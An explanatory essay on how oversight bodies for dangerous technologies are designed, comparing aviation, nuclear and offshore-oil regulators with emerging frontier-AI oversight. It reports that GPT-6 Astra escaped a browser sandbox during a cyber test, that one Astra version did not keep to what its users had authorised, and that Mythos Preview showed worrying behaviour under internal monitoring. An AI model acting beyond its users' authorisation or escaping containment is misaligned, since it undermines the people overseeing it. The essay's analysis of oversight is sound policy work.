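# Designing institutions to oversee the development, production and use of a dangerous new technology

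## The stages of a hazardous technology and the tasks of its overseers

Technologies such as nuclear reactors, airliners, offshore oil wells and laboratories that alter genes can kill people who never chose to use them. Over the twentieth century, governments set up agencies and committees to oversee each of these. Such an *oversight body* checks a hazardous activity and, in some designs, can stop it. In 2026 companies and governments are setting up similar bodies for *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Like earlier founders, they must decide whom to appoint, what the appointees may forbid, and whom the appointees should answer to.

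Scholars disagree about how far the older cases can guide the new one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software and so harder for inspectors to detect than uranium, that it changes faster than institutions respond, and that private firms build it, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even if it can't be copied, because finding out why a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right for the design of institutions, since a case shows what an arrangement did under its own conditions and designers still have to check whether those conditions hold elsewhere.

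### Design, production and use

The *life cycle* of a technology has three stages. *Design*, which includes development, runs from the first idea to a settled and tested plan. *Production* is making the technology to that plan. *Use* begins when somebody puts it to work.

In *How it Works* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, describes its part in certifying a new airliner built there. The manufacturer briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies for a type certificate, the approval of a design. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet, and adds special conditions where the ordinary rules do not fit. For each rule, the manufacturer drafts a plan for showing compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. It builds prototypes, FAA inspectors check them, and test flights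 follow under the agency's oversight. If the findings confirm that the design complies, the FAA issues the type certificate. Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer, which proposes the methods, supplies the engineering data and conducts extensive tests of its own.

The textbook *Airworthiness* explains that the type certificate attests that the design meets the requirements, while permission to operate an aircraft comes from a separate airworthiness certificate. Production comes between the two. The FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system before it grants a production certificate, which the agency's page *Production Certificates* describes as an approval to manufacture duplicates of the approved design. A manufacturer that holds one may then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds without further proof. The stage of use begins when the airline takes over.

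An AI model goes through the same stages, though the boundaries between them are less clear. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026. A model's design stage consists of training and testing. Developers train a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, its weights, until it performs well on the material and tasks they give it. OpenAI told reporters that Astra came out of its largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 processors at a site in Texas and had other AI models helping to supervise (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which experts had the model attack a hardened web browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws, chained them together, escaped the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI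 concluded that the model had reached the level of cyber capability that its own safety policy calls Critical.

A finished AI model is a file that can be copied at almost no cost, so it needs no factory, and a thief with the file and enough computers has the whole product. Production in AI therefore means making and securing the trained model and the systems that run it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, lists encryption of the saved copies and tighter limits on who can access them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model's abilities and dangers also depend increasingly on the software that connects it to tools and on the computing power behind it. They conclude that a law should apply to the large developers, because a rule based on a model's features may soon be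 out of date.

AI developers use a new model before any customer does. They put it to work in their own offices as soon as they can, largely to write code and speed up research on the next model, whereas aircraft makers do not put uncertified prototypes into airline service. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this use of AI systems within the company that develops them *internal deployment*, and finds that in most of the cases it examined the word "deploy" can be read more broadly than public or commercial release. A rule about deployment might therefore already apply to a model that no outsider has used. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that external oversight of this stage is limited, and propose that developers disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they run internally.

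There is good evidence that internal use should count as use. Anthropic suspected during the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview that the model would be unusually capable. According to its 2026 system card, the company reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours, its first such review, before opening an early version to staff on 24 February. A small group of outside partners received the model more than a month later. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that, by Anthropic's own account, the most worrying behaviour appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. A check made only before public release would have come after the model had already acted inside the company's systems. OpenAI has since taken a similar approach with Astra, whose system card describes an evaluation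 that a model must pass before internal use, a first period of restricted use, and monitors that alert people who can halt the work.

The stages also overlap and feed back into each other. A developer keeps training a model while its staff use an earlier version, and the earlier version may help to build the later one. An overseer of AI who waits for a finished design, as an overseer of aircraft can, may therefore wait a long time.

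### Five tasks

Overseers do five things. They *set rules*, as the FAA does when it sets the certification basis. They *grant permission*, which in aviation means issuing certificates. They *inspect* prototypes, factories and records. They *stop* work or take a product out of service, as when a regulator grounds a fleet. And they *investigate* accidents and near misses, so that later rules and designs take account of what went wrong.

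Requiring a firm to get permission before it starts work puts the burden of producing evidence on the firm, and the work does not begin if nobody decides. An overseer that can only stop work already under way has to produce the evidence itself, and the work continues in the absence of a decision. Some of the scholars Hatz reviewed want AI law to follow nuclear regulation by requiring developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance.

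Investigation also needs preparation. Hatz reports that people who study nuclear power and aviation consider incident reporting crucial to the safety gains in both industries, and that one of them advises AI developers to decide in advance which events they must report. This is sensible advice, because a firm that waits until after an embarrassing event to decide whether it was reportable has an incentive to say it wasn't.

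One body may carry out all five tasks, or several may share them. In American civil aviation, the FAA sets the rules, issues certificates, inspects and grounds aircraft, while a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. This separation is useful because investigators may find that the regulator's own approval was the mistake. For AI, Hatz found that several authors favoured a single external body with a clear mandate for auditing or incident response. Others preferred to have private auditors check a developer's governance and security under public supervision, while a public body tests the most dangerous capabilities itself.

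A task can also apply to any of the three stages. For instance, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the material used to train a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release. The rule concerns design, but the public learned what the summary contains only after design was over.

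### Who advises and who decides

An oversight body may *advise*, giving an opinion that somebody else is free to ignore, or it may *decide* the matter itself. A body's name is a poor guide to its role, since a "board" or an "authority" may do either. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. The testers' role was advisory, because Anthropic used their results in its own assessment and one of its officers made the final determination of how the new model affected the overall risk.

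The same body can move from one role to the other. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier models in July 2026, as TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* recounts. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would then have a veto, even if its testers and tests stayed the same.

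*Stop power* is the formal right to halt development, production or use. In a *single authority* design, one body makes the final decision on safety. In a *multi-party design*, two or more bodies or interests share that decision, or each can block it. A single authority can act quickly and has nobody else to blame, but its errors go uncorrected. Several parties can catch one another's errors, but they take longer to act, and sometimes each assumes that another has checked. A government may also hold stop power without a dedicated agency. TechCentral interprets the Fable 5 shutdown of 2026 as proof that Washington can switch off the most powerful models overnight.

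*Composition* means who sits on an oversight body, who appoints them and whom they answer to. Two boards with identical legal powers may behave quite differently if the company's chief executive can dismiss the members of only one. Composition matters because of *capture*, in which an overseer drifts towards the interests of those it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery, because inspectors meet the firm's engineers every week but rarely meet the public, depend on the firm for information, and may hope to work there one day.

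### Why the firm and the public want different things

A *promoter* is anyone who gains from building, selling or deploying a technology. Promoters are usually firms, but a government agency can be one too, as the US Atomic Energy Commission was when it both encouraged and licensed nuclear power.

The conflict of interest is easy to overstate. Promoters do not want accidents. The trouble is that a firm collects much of the gain from speed and sales, while much of the harm from an accident falls on other people. Suppose that an earlier release is worth *G* to the firm, that the haste adds a probability *p* of an accident causing harm *H*, and that the firm itself would bear a share *s* of that harm. A firm that looks only to its own account releases early whenever

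*G* > *p* × *s* × *H*.

Suppose a month's head start is worth $300 million to a firm, but skipping a month of testing to get it adds a 1 in 200 chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million. If the firm would bear a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is only $50 million, so it releases the product. Someone who counted everyone's losses would wait, unless customers gained more than $200 million from having the product a month sooner. Overseers should keep that possible gain in mind, because delay also harms people, and an overseer who is blamed for accidents but never for delay will tend to refuse too often.

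Reputation, liability and insurance all raise the share *s* and so give a firm its own reasons to be careful. Airlines stop ordering aircraft that crash, for example. Reputation works best when the customer is the person at risk, and less well when the victims are strangers, as they would be if somebody used a model to attack a water supply. Liability makes the firm pay for damage to strangers too, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and a court must first trace the harm to its product. Insurers can charge a careless firm more if they know enough to tell it from a careful one. Nuclear law combines liability and insurance. Hatz describes regimes that direct all claims to the plant's operator, often cap the amount, and require insurance or a government indemnity. The cap and the indemnity make the industry insurable but leave the public to bear part of the loss.

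Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks that such reasons suffice. ETV Bharat reports in *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) that he has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and that Meta believes each firm should be responsible for the safety of its own products. He would have a case if *s* were close to one and there were no rivals.

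Competition weakens the incentive to wait. If waiting a month means permanently losing customers to a rival, *G* may be $2 billion instead of $300 million, and then even a firm that bore all the expected harm would release. Most of that $2 billion is not a gain to society, because one firm takes it from another. A firm may also reason that its rival will release something equally dangerous anyway, so its own restraint would do little to improve safety. Hatz cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the same model, spending on safety can even raise the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

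Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) illustrates this pressure. OpenAI had withheld one version of Astra, partly because the model did not keep closely enough to what its users had authorised, and had briefly paused the training of its most capable systems. It was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. OpenAI acted on its wish for safety, but it had to decide how long to wait while bearing the financial cost of waiting. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that it finds it alarming how fast the world is moving towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry, yet it is building such systems itself.

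An oversight body is supposed to put somebody into the decision who does not share the promoter's reward. Whether the choice of members can achieve that, or whether money, information and legal powers matter more, depends on how a designer answers the following questions:

1. May the promoter of a technology also be its overseer?
2. Should one authority oversee the whole life cycle?
3. Should work go ahead only when two or more parties agree?
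4. Should design, production and use each need a separate permission?
5. Who should sit on the body, and how many votes should it take to approve or to stop?
6. What will secure its information, its money and its members' tenure?
7. For frontier AI, which of these powers belong inside the company, which with an industry body and which with government?
8. Would the chosen design have changed what happened in the AI incidents of 2026?

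## Deciding whether the promoter may also be the overseer

When a technology is new, most of the people in government who understand it work for the agency developing it. Making that agency responsible for safety too saves time and uses the best available experts. The United States did this with nuclear power and offshore oil, and Japan with nuclear power. In each case the government later separated the two jobs, though in July 2026 the United States partly reversed one of those separations.

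### The Atomic Energy Commission

For its first eight years, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had no private industry to regulate. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five commissioners in charge of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses American reactors, calls a virtual government monopoly. Congress was mainly concerned with secrecy, raw materials and new weapons, and the act did not allow private commercial use of atomic energy.

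A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, opened civilian nuclear power to private companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* explains that Congress now told the AEC both to encourage the use of nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to slow the industry's growth. In *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker (1997) call writing the first rules a demanding and uncertain task that stirred up conflicting views.

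Any sensible regulator tries to avoid excessive requirements, but at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the commissioners who decided what was excessive also had to answer for how fast the industry grew. Companies would complain at once about a rule that was too strict, while one that was too weak might cause no trouble for decades. Safety also had to compete with the AEC's military work. According to the sequel to Mazuzan and Walker's history, the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to nuclear weapons and to promoting commercial power.

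During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, the siting of plants and the environment were too lax. The dispute became most intense over emergency cooling. Most American reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, the fuel can melt unless a back-up system quickly floods it with more water. In January 1972 the AEC opened a public hearing on its rules for these systems. The hearing took up about six months, spread over a year and a half, and became the main public forum for debate about whether nuclear plants were safe. The AEC announced new requirements in December 1973.

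The AEC did regulate in the end, but it was judging reactors of a kind it had encouraged electricity companies to build. Critics therefore had grounds to distrust any finding that favoured the reactors, even a technically correct one. In September 1974 a senior engineer at the government's reactor laboratory in Idaho publicly resigned and made serious allegations against the AEC.

By then, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. Supporters had their own reason, since a licence from a distrusted agency does little to reassure people who live near a plant. The reform also directly helped the promotion of nuclear power. President Nixon had recommended a new agency for energy research and development, and the AEC, chaired by Dixy Lee Ray, had supported the idea.

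President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which broke up the AEC, on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration both opened on 19 January 1975. The development agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and the department and the NRC both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. The NRC has five commissioners, as the AEC had, but it describes its only task as regulating civilian nuclear activities for public safety. Separation did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, though nobody can know how an undivided AEC would have handled that plant.

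In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic recommend the 1954 nuclear framework as a lesson for AI. They argue for clear, centralised federal rules that encourage commercial development, and they credit the framework with generations of safe innovation. But for about fifty of the seventy years since 1954, the safety regulator was the separate NRC. This doesn't undermine their case for a single federal regulator, because the NRC is one too. The AEC's double role as promoter and regulator is harder to defend as a model, since Congress ended it after twenty years.

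### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them, and policed the safety of their drilling. James Watt, the secretary of the interior, created it in 1982 as a reform. The US Geological Survey had struggled to combine collecting royalties with its scientific work, and the designers of the MMS thought they were correcting a bad combination of duties. According to the Cato Institute, politicians and the government's own auditors widely approved.

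In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012), a doctoral thesis on agencies with competing duties, recounts the argument that followed. Critics said that an agency meant to promote offshore oil production could hardly be strict with the producers, especially when more production meant more revenue. President Obama spoke of "a scandalously close relationship" between the companies and their regulator. Within about a month of the explosion, the Department of the Interior had begun to divide that regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS). A separate revenue office was in place by October 2010, and a year later the department gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

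The department acted before a full inquiry could have established how much the structure had contributed. Pressure from Congress may also have contributed. According to the Cato Institute, Congress nearly abolished the MMS in the 1990s, and the agency then made itself useful by increasing leasing and bringing in money, particularly after a 1995 law reduced royalties on deepwater oil. Moving the inspectors to another agency does not remove that sort of pressure, but it means they no longer work for the officials who have to respond to it.

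Part of the separation has since ended. In April 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would merge the leasing and safety bureaus, and promised to keep all existing protections. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* places leasing, safety and environmental enforcement under one director, but leaves revenue with its separate office to avoid conflicts of interest there.

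The department's case is partly about cost. The two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, although their offices were already side by side in several cities, and their officials had to coordinate with each other. The order also asserts that reviews of Deepwater Horizon traced the disaster mainly to companies' operational failures, and did not find its root causes in how the MMS was organised. But a safety regulator exists to catch such failures, so the finding leaves open whether a better regulator would have caught them.

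The energy lawyer Jim Noe, in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), denies that oil companies pushed for the merger and calls it a long-discussed efficiency measure. The campaign group NRDC, in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, says an independent commission found dangerous conflicts of interest in the old arrangement. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports warnings from people who investigated how the industry was regulated in that period. The savings are plausible, but the order also lists a promoter's goal, the administration's policy of "energy dominance", among the things that the merged body should advance.

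### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before 2011 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) oversaw Japan's reactors from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity needed to cool the reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, damaging the cores of three. Japan's parliament appointed an inquiry independent of the ministries, which interviewed 1,167 people.

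*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the whole plant. NISA knew that TEPCO had prepared no remedy, but gave it no specific instructions to find one. At one point NISA told the operators of nuclear plants that they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the report explaining why. The commission had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this because NISA had not answered several requests.

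The inquiry treated NISA's place in the ministry as something that made matters worse, but it traced the regulators' capture to their lack of expertise. A regulator that can't judge a safety case for itself has to rely on the company's judgement, whichever ministry it belongs to. Japan also had a second body outside the promoting ministry, the Nuclear Safety Commission in the prime minister's Cabinet Office. It was only advisory, and the inquiry found that it too had gone along with TEPCO's inaction.

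By August 2011 the government had announced that it would move nuclear safety to the Environment Ministry. The next year, the inquiry warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not solve the problem. This warning is relevant to the composition of any oversight body, because moving inspectors to another ministry changes whom they answer to but does not add to their knowledge.

### Why effort goes to the rewarded task

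In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the *multitask argument*, a general account of what happens when a worker has several duties and the employer can measure some better than others. The worker divides limited time according to what each hour earns. If the employer pays well for the duty that is easy to measure, the worker takes hours away from the other, even if the employer values it more. The employer can reduce the reward for the measured duty, but this also weakens effort on it. The employer can instead give the two duties to different people, so that neither person gains by neglecting one duty for the other.

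Public agencies fit this account fairly well. Ministers and legislators can count licences, leases and revenue every year. But safety checking succeeds when an accident does not happen, so a lucky agency may have the same record as a careful one for a long time.

Suppose that an agency has 100 staff-days to spend. A day of licensing is worth 1 to society and a day of safety checking is worth 2, but the agency's masters reward only licensing. The agency therefore spends every day on licensing and produces a value of 100. Now suppose that the government divides the days equally between a licensing agency and a safety agency, and rewards each for its own job. Together they produce

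50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150.

However, a separate overseer may know less than people who worked beside the licensing staff. Let *k* be the fraction of a checking day's value that remains after separation. The two agencies then produce 50 + 100*k*. If separation halves the value of checking, *k* is one half, the total falls back to 100, and separation yields no gain.

The example also shows how much checking a combined agency must do to make separation unnecessary. If it spends *x* days on checking in spite of its rewards, it produces (100 − *x*) + 2*x*, or 100 + *x*. Suppose separation would reduce the value of checking by a fifth. Two agencies would then produce 130, and a single agency would do as well if its leaders kept 30 of the 100 days for checking. Anyone choosing between the designs therefore has to estimate both how much knowledge separation would destroy and how much checking the combined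 agency would do anyway.

Splitting a real agency is more complicated than the example suggests. A second agency needs its own director, lawyers and computers, which is much of the Interior Department's complaint about the offshore bureaus. Licensing officials may also do their work less well if they no longer hear from inspectors. The example also assumes that somebody rewards the new agency for good checking. If the same minister appoints its head and complains only about delays, the new agency may put less effort into checking too. A separate safety agency may also refuse too often, whereas a combined one has to weigh the benefits of what it forbids.

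### Carrigan's evidence

Disasters draw attention to the agencies that presided over them, so a list of disasters is a poor test of whether combined agencies do worse in general. Christopher Carrigan tried a broader test, using the grades that the White House budget office gave nearly all federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. He took the part of each grade that measured whether a programme had achieved its goals, and averaged it within each agency, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. This produced scores out of 100 for 144 agencies, based on 1,062 programmes. He classed an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

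| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 |

The multiple-purpose regulators scored about 9 points below all the other agencies taken together. The gap was about 9.5 points when Carrigan adjusted for agencies' funding and political leaning, and the same size when he compared agencies within the same department.

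Carrigan then looked at the two kinds of work separately. Multiple-purpose regulators averaged 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest, so on these figures the typical combined agency is mediocre at both. This fits poorly with the multitask argument, which predicts that an agency will do the rewarded job well and the other badly. It also fits poorly with the usual explanation of the MMS and NISA, that promotion crowded out safety.

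Confusion about goals may be part of the reason. In a survey of federal staff, 29 per cent of those in multiple-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against about 32 per cent elsewhere, which is a small difference. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. For example, an official who has persuaded a company to bid for a lease may find it hard to threaten that company with closure later.

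The budget office scored programmes against their own stated goals, so an agency with timid safety goals could score well while neglecting safety, and the equal scores on the two kinds of work may partly reflect this. The Cato Institute, reviewing the book that Carrigan made from his thesis, notes that the executive branch was grading its own programmes, and that a heavy-handed regulator might score well while doing great damage to an industry. Politics also affected the scores. A shift in political leaning about as large as that from the Labor Department to the more conservative Interior Department went with an extra 11 points, more than the whole effect of combining functions. Carrigan corrects for this and argues that other errors are unlikely to affect multiple-purpose regulators in particular. Still, the comparison includes only 11 pure regulators, and governments may combine functions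 most often where the work is already hardest. The results make a general weakness in combined agencies likely, but they can't show that separating any particular agency would improve it.

Carrigan argues that giving one regulator competing missions can still be better than separating them in some cases, mainly because the goals may conflict while the work behind them needs close coordination. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates and supervises banks. After the financial crisis of 2008, critics told Congress that it might go easy on weak banks to hide its own mistakes in monetary policy. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and others replied that supervising banks gave it the knowledge it needed to lend to them in an emergency and to set policy well. Congress left supervision with the central bank but created a vice chairman to take charge of it. It moved consumer protection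 to a new bureau, which is formally part of the Federal Reserve but has its own head, appointed by the president.

Such partitions inside an agency are a compromise between joining and separating. Carrigan points out that they make each group's goal clearer but can also cut off the close contact that was the reason for keeping the groups together. He adds that politicians and public opinion shape an agency's priorities whatever its structure. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* gives *Structured to Fail* some support on this point. It used the annual reports of three American bank regulators from the 1960s to 2006 to trace how much attention they gave to consumer rules. That attention varied with political conditions, financial crises and each agency's history, and the study questions whether structure has been an important cause of regulatory failure.

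### When to separate

The case for separating the promoter from the overseer is strongest when the two jobs require opposite attitudes to the same companies and when powerful people track the promoter's output. Both were true of the MMS. The case is stronger still if an accident could kill many people outside the industry, because each day of checking is then more valuable and justifies some loss of coordination. One agency can both collect statistics and give safety advice without much harm, since neither task requires an official to court and restrain the same firm.

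A separate overseer also needs enough knowledge to disagree, so it must have its own engineers and a legal right to the company's data. Dividing an existing agency helps because the safety staff bring experience that a newly founded body would lack. They may also bring their old habits, as the Japanese inquiry feared. If the only people who understand a technology work for its promoter, a government might reasonably begin with a combined agency, train a separate safety staff inside it, and set a date for the division. A natural date for American nuclear power would have been 1954, when private companies entered the field and the AEC began to have a reason to please them.

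A combined agency can be failing long before there is an accident. NISA gave the clearest sign when it asked the operators to supply the reasons for not regulating them. Another sign is a hazard that the regulator and the company both acknowledge but that neither has set a deadline for fixing. A third is serious doubts reaching the public through a resignation letter, as they did in Idaho, because staff who expect the agency to listen seldom need to leave it. A legislator could ask how often the safety staff have stopped or delayed a project that the agency's leaders wanted, and what happened to those staff afterwards. If they have never done so in many years, the checks had little force, unless every project was sound. Carrigan's results suggest watching the agency's promotional work too, since slow and confused licensing may have the same cause as weak inspection.

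These questions will soon apply to the Marine Minerals Administration. Under the July order, its director has nine months to settle the new structure, including clear internal lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on steps taken to expand and modernise inspections. The secretary will learn less from the number of inspections than from whether an inspector can shut down a platform without first asking the officials who leased the seabed beneath it.

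## Giving one authority the whole life cycle

A government can put a single office in charge of a technology from design to disposal, instead of separating the promoter from the overseer. This arrangement appeals because the people who design the technology must also build, run and repair it, so they have to deal with the consequences of their own mistakes. The United States used it to build the atomic bomb and again to put reactors in warships.

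### The Manhattan Project

In the summer of 1942, the US Army began taking over work on the bomb from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush. The two shared control for a few months. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could settle disagreements between the Army and the scientists' executive committee, which made it harder to obtain scarce materials. On 17 September the Army gave the whole project to Colonel Leslie Groves, who had managed the building of the Pentagon. Within two days, according to the Department of Energy, he had moved to obtain a production site in Tennessee and won the project a higher priority for materials.

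On 23 September the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and his advisers placed a small Military Policy Committee above Groves. Bush chaired it, with the chemist James Conant as his alternate. Rear Admiral William Purnell represented the Navy and Major General Wilhelm Styer the Army. Accounts differ on whether Groves was a member. Bush (1942) listed him as one in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, but according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Military Policy Committee*, Styer replaced him as the Army's member. Groves may also have helped to choose the size of the committee that supervised him. According to the same entry, Stimson had wanted seven or nine members, but Groves preferred three because he could keep three people well informed.

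Bush described the committee as in general charge of developing and manufacturing the bomb, and of the plans for its use. In November 1942, acting on recommendations from Groves and Conant, the committee cancelled the centrifuge method of making bomb material and moved three other methods to full-scale plants without building pilot plants, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The scientists' committee approved these decisions two days later. Stimson, Vice President Henry Wallace and General George Marshall ranked above them all and kept authority over broad policy.

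The committee did consider safety. Bush's report, dated 15 December 1942, warned of a very slight chance that the work would destroy all life over a large area of unknown size. It suggested that the pile, an early type of reactor, might need an isolated site where only plant workers would be at risk. Groves (1942) had already recorded the committee's decision to look for such a site. Bush also asked the president to let the government pay for any damage and defend its contractors in court. This reduced the contractors' share of the harm, *s* in the earlier example about a firm's incentives, to almost nothing. The contractors might not have signed without this indemnity, but it left the project's own leaders to decide how much risk was acceptable. The project's medical and safety staff worked under Groves and could not overrule him.

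The arrangement worked quickly. Bush's committee estimated in 1942 that there was a good chance of starting to produce bombs by the middle of 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July of that year. The committee expected the programme to cost about $400 million, but the final bill was around $2 billion.

The same few people were also the first to discuss where to drop the bomb. At a meeting that Makhijani dates to 5 May 1943, the Military Policy Committee favoured bombing a Japanese fleet at the Pacific harbour of Truk, where a bomb that failed to explode would sink into deep water. The members agreed to put off reporting to higher authority until about August, because so much was still indefinite. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* notes that secrecy kept the weapon entirely out of the military strategic planners' deliberations.

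Wider advice came only in May 1945, when Stimson, with President Truman's approval, formed and chaired the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb's use and postwar atomic policy. The other members were Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, one senior official each from the Navy and the State Department, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman. Four leading scientists from the project, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the committee as its Scientific Panel. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* describes how, at the meeting on 31 May, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to Japan first. Others objected that it might be a dud, or that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area. The group recommended using the bomb soon and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

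A group of scientists under James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed, arguing that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon would start an arms race. The Interim Committee sent the question to its Scientific Panel, which sided with the original recommendation but also advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it (Science Panel 1945). The committee advised Truman only to mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviet Union.

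Design and production therefore had one commander, and nobody independent of the project had the right to stop it on grounds of safety or use. The Interim Committee could only advise, and the scientists who advised it had built the weapon. Groves also led the group that selected targets. A superior could still intervene on a particular point, as Stimson did when he removed Kyoto from the list because of its cultural importance. In a 1963 interview with Fred Freed, Groves recalled that nobody in a top position had ever questioned that the bomb would be used if it worked. An independent board might also have decided to use the bomb in the middle of a war, but it would have had to consider whether to do so.

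### The naval reactor programme

The reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers are the best evidence for a single authority. In 1949 Captain Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, took charge of naval reactors at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) while holding the matching job in the Navy's Bureau of Ships. He could write a request as a naval officer and approve it as an AEC official. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, put to sea in January 1955. Rickover ran the programme until 1982.

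When Admiral Hyman Rickover left the naval nuclear propulsion programme, President Reagan preserved the arrangement in Executive Order 12344, which Congress wrote into law in 1984. One director still heads both halves of the programme, one in the Navy and the other in the Department of Energy, where the director is now a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion and serves for eight years, unless the secretaries of the Navy and Energy agree to shorten or extend the term. Naval officers commonly change posts every two or three years, so a director who puts off a repair is more likely than most officers to still be in the post when the part fails. But directors can leave early, as Admiral John Richardson did in 2015, when he became head of the Navy after about three years as director.

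The director is responsible for research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal. Two government-owned laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, design the reactors. The director's representatives in laboratories and shipyards report to headquarters, so a local manager with a deadline cannot easily suppress bad news. Officers train on reactors or simulators ashore before they go to sea, and Rickover interviewed the candidates himself. A captain commands the ship but cannot redesign its reactor or rewrite the operating procedures. When a ship retires, the programme sends its used fuel to Idaho and buries the emptied reactor compartment at Hanford in Washington State. The core of the arrangement is that one organisation keeps technical responsibility throughout, so an engineer who specifies a valve that is hard to inspect creates work for his own organisation for the next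 thirty years.

Outsiders review the programme, but the Navy and the director decide whether to run a naval reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its committee of reactor experts have reviewed new naval designs, although the commission does not license them. The government's auditors examined the programme's laboratories and sites in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies.

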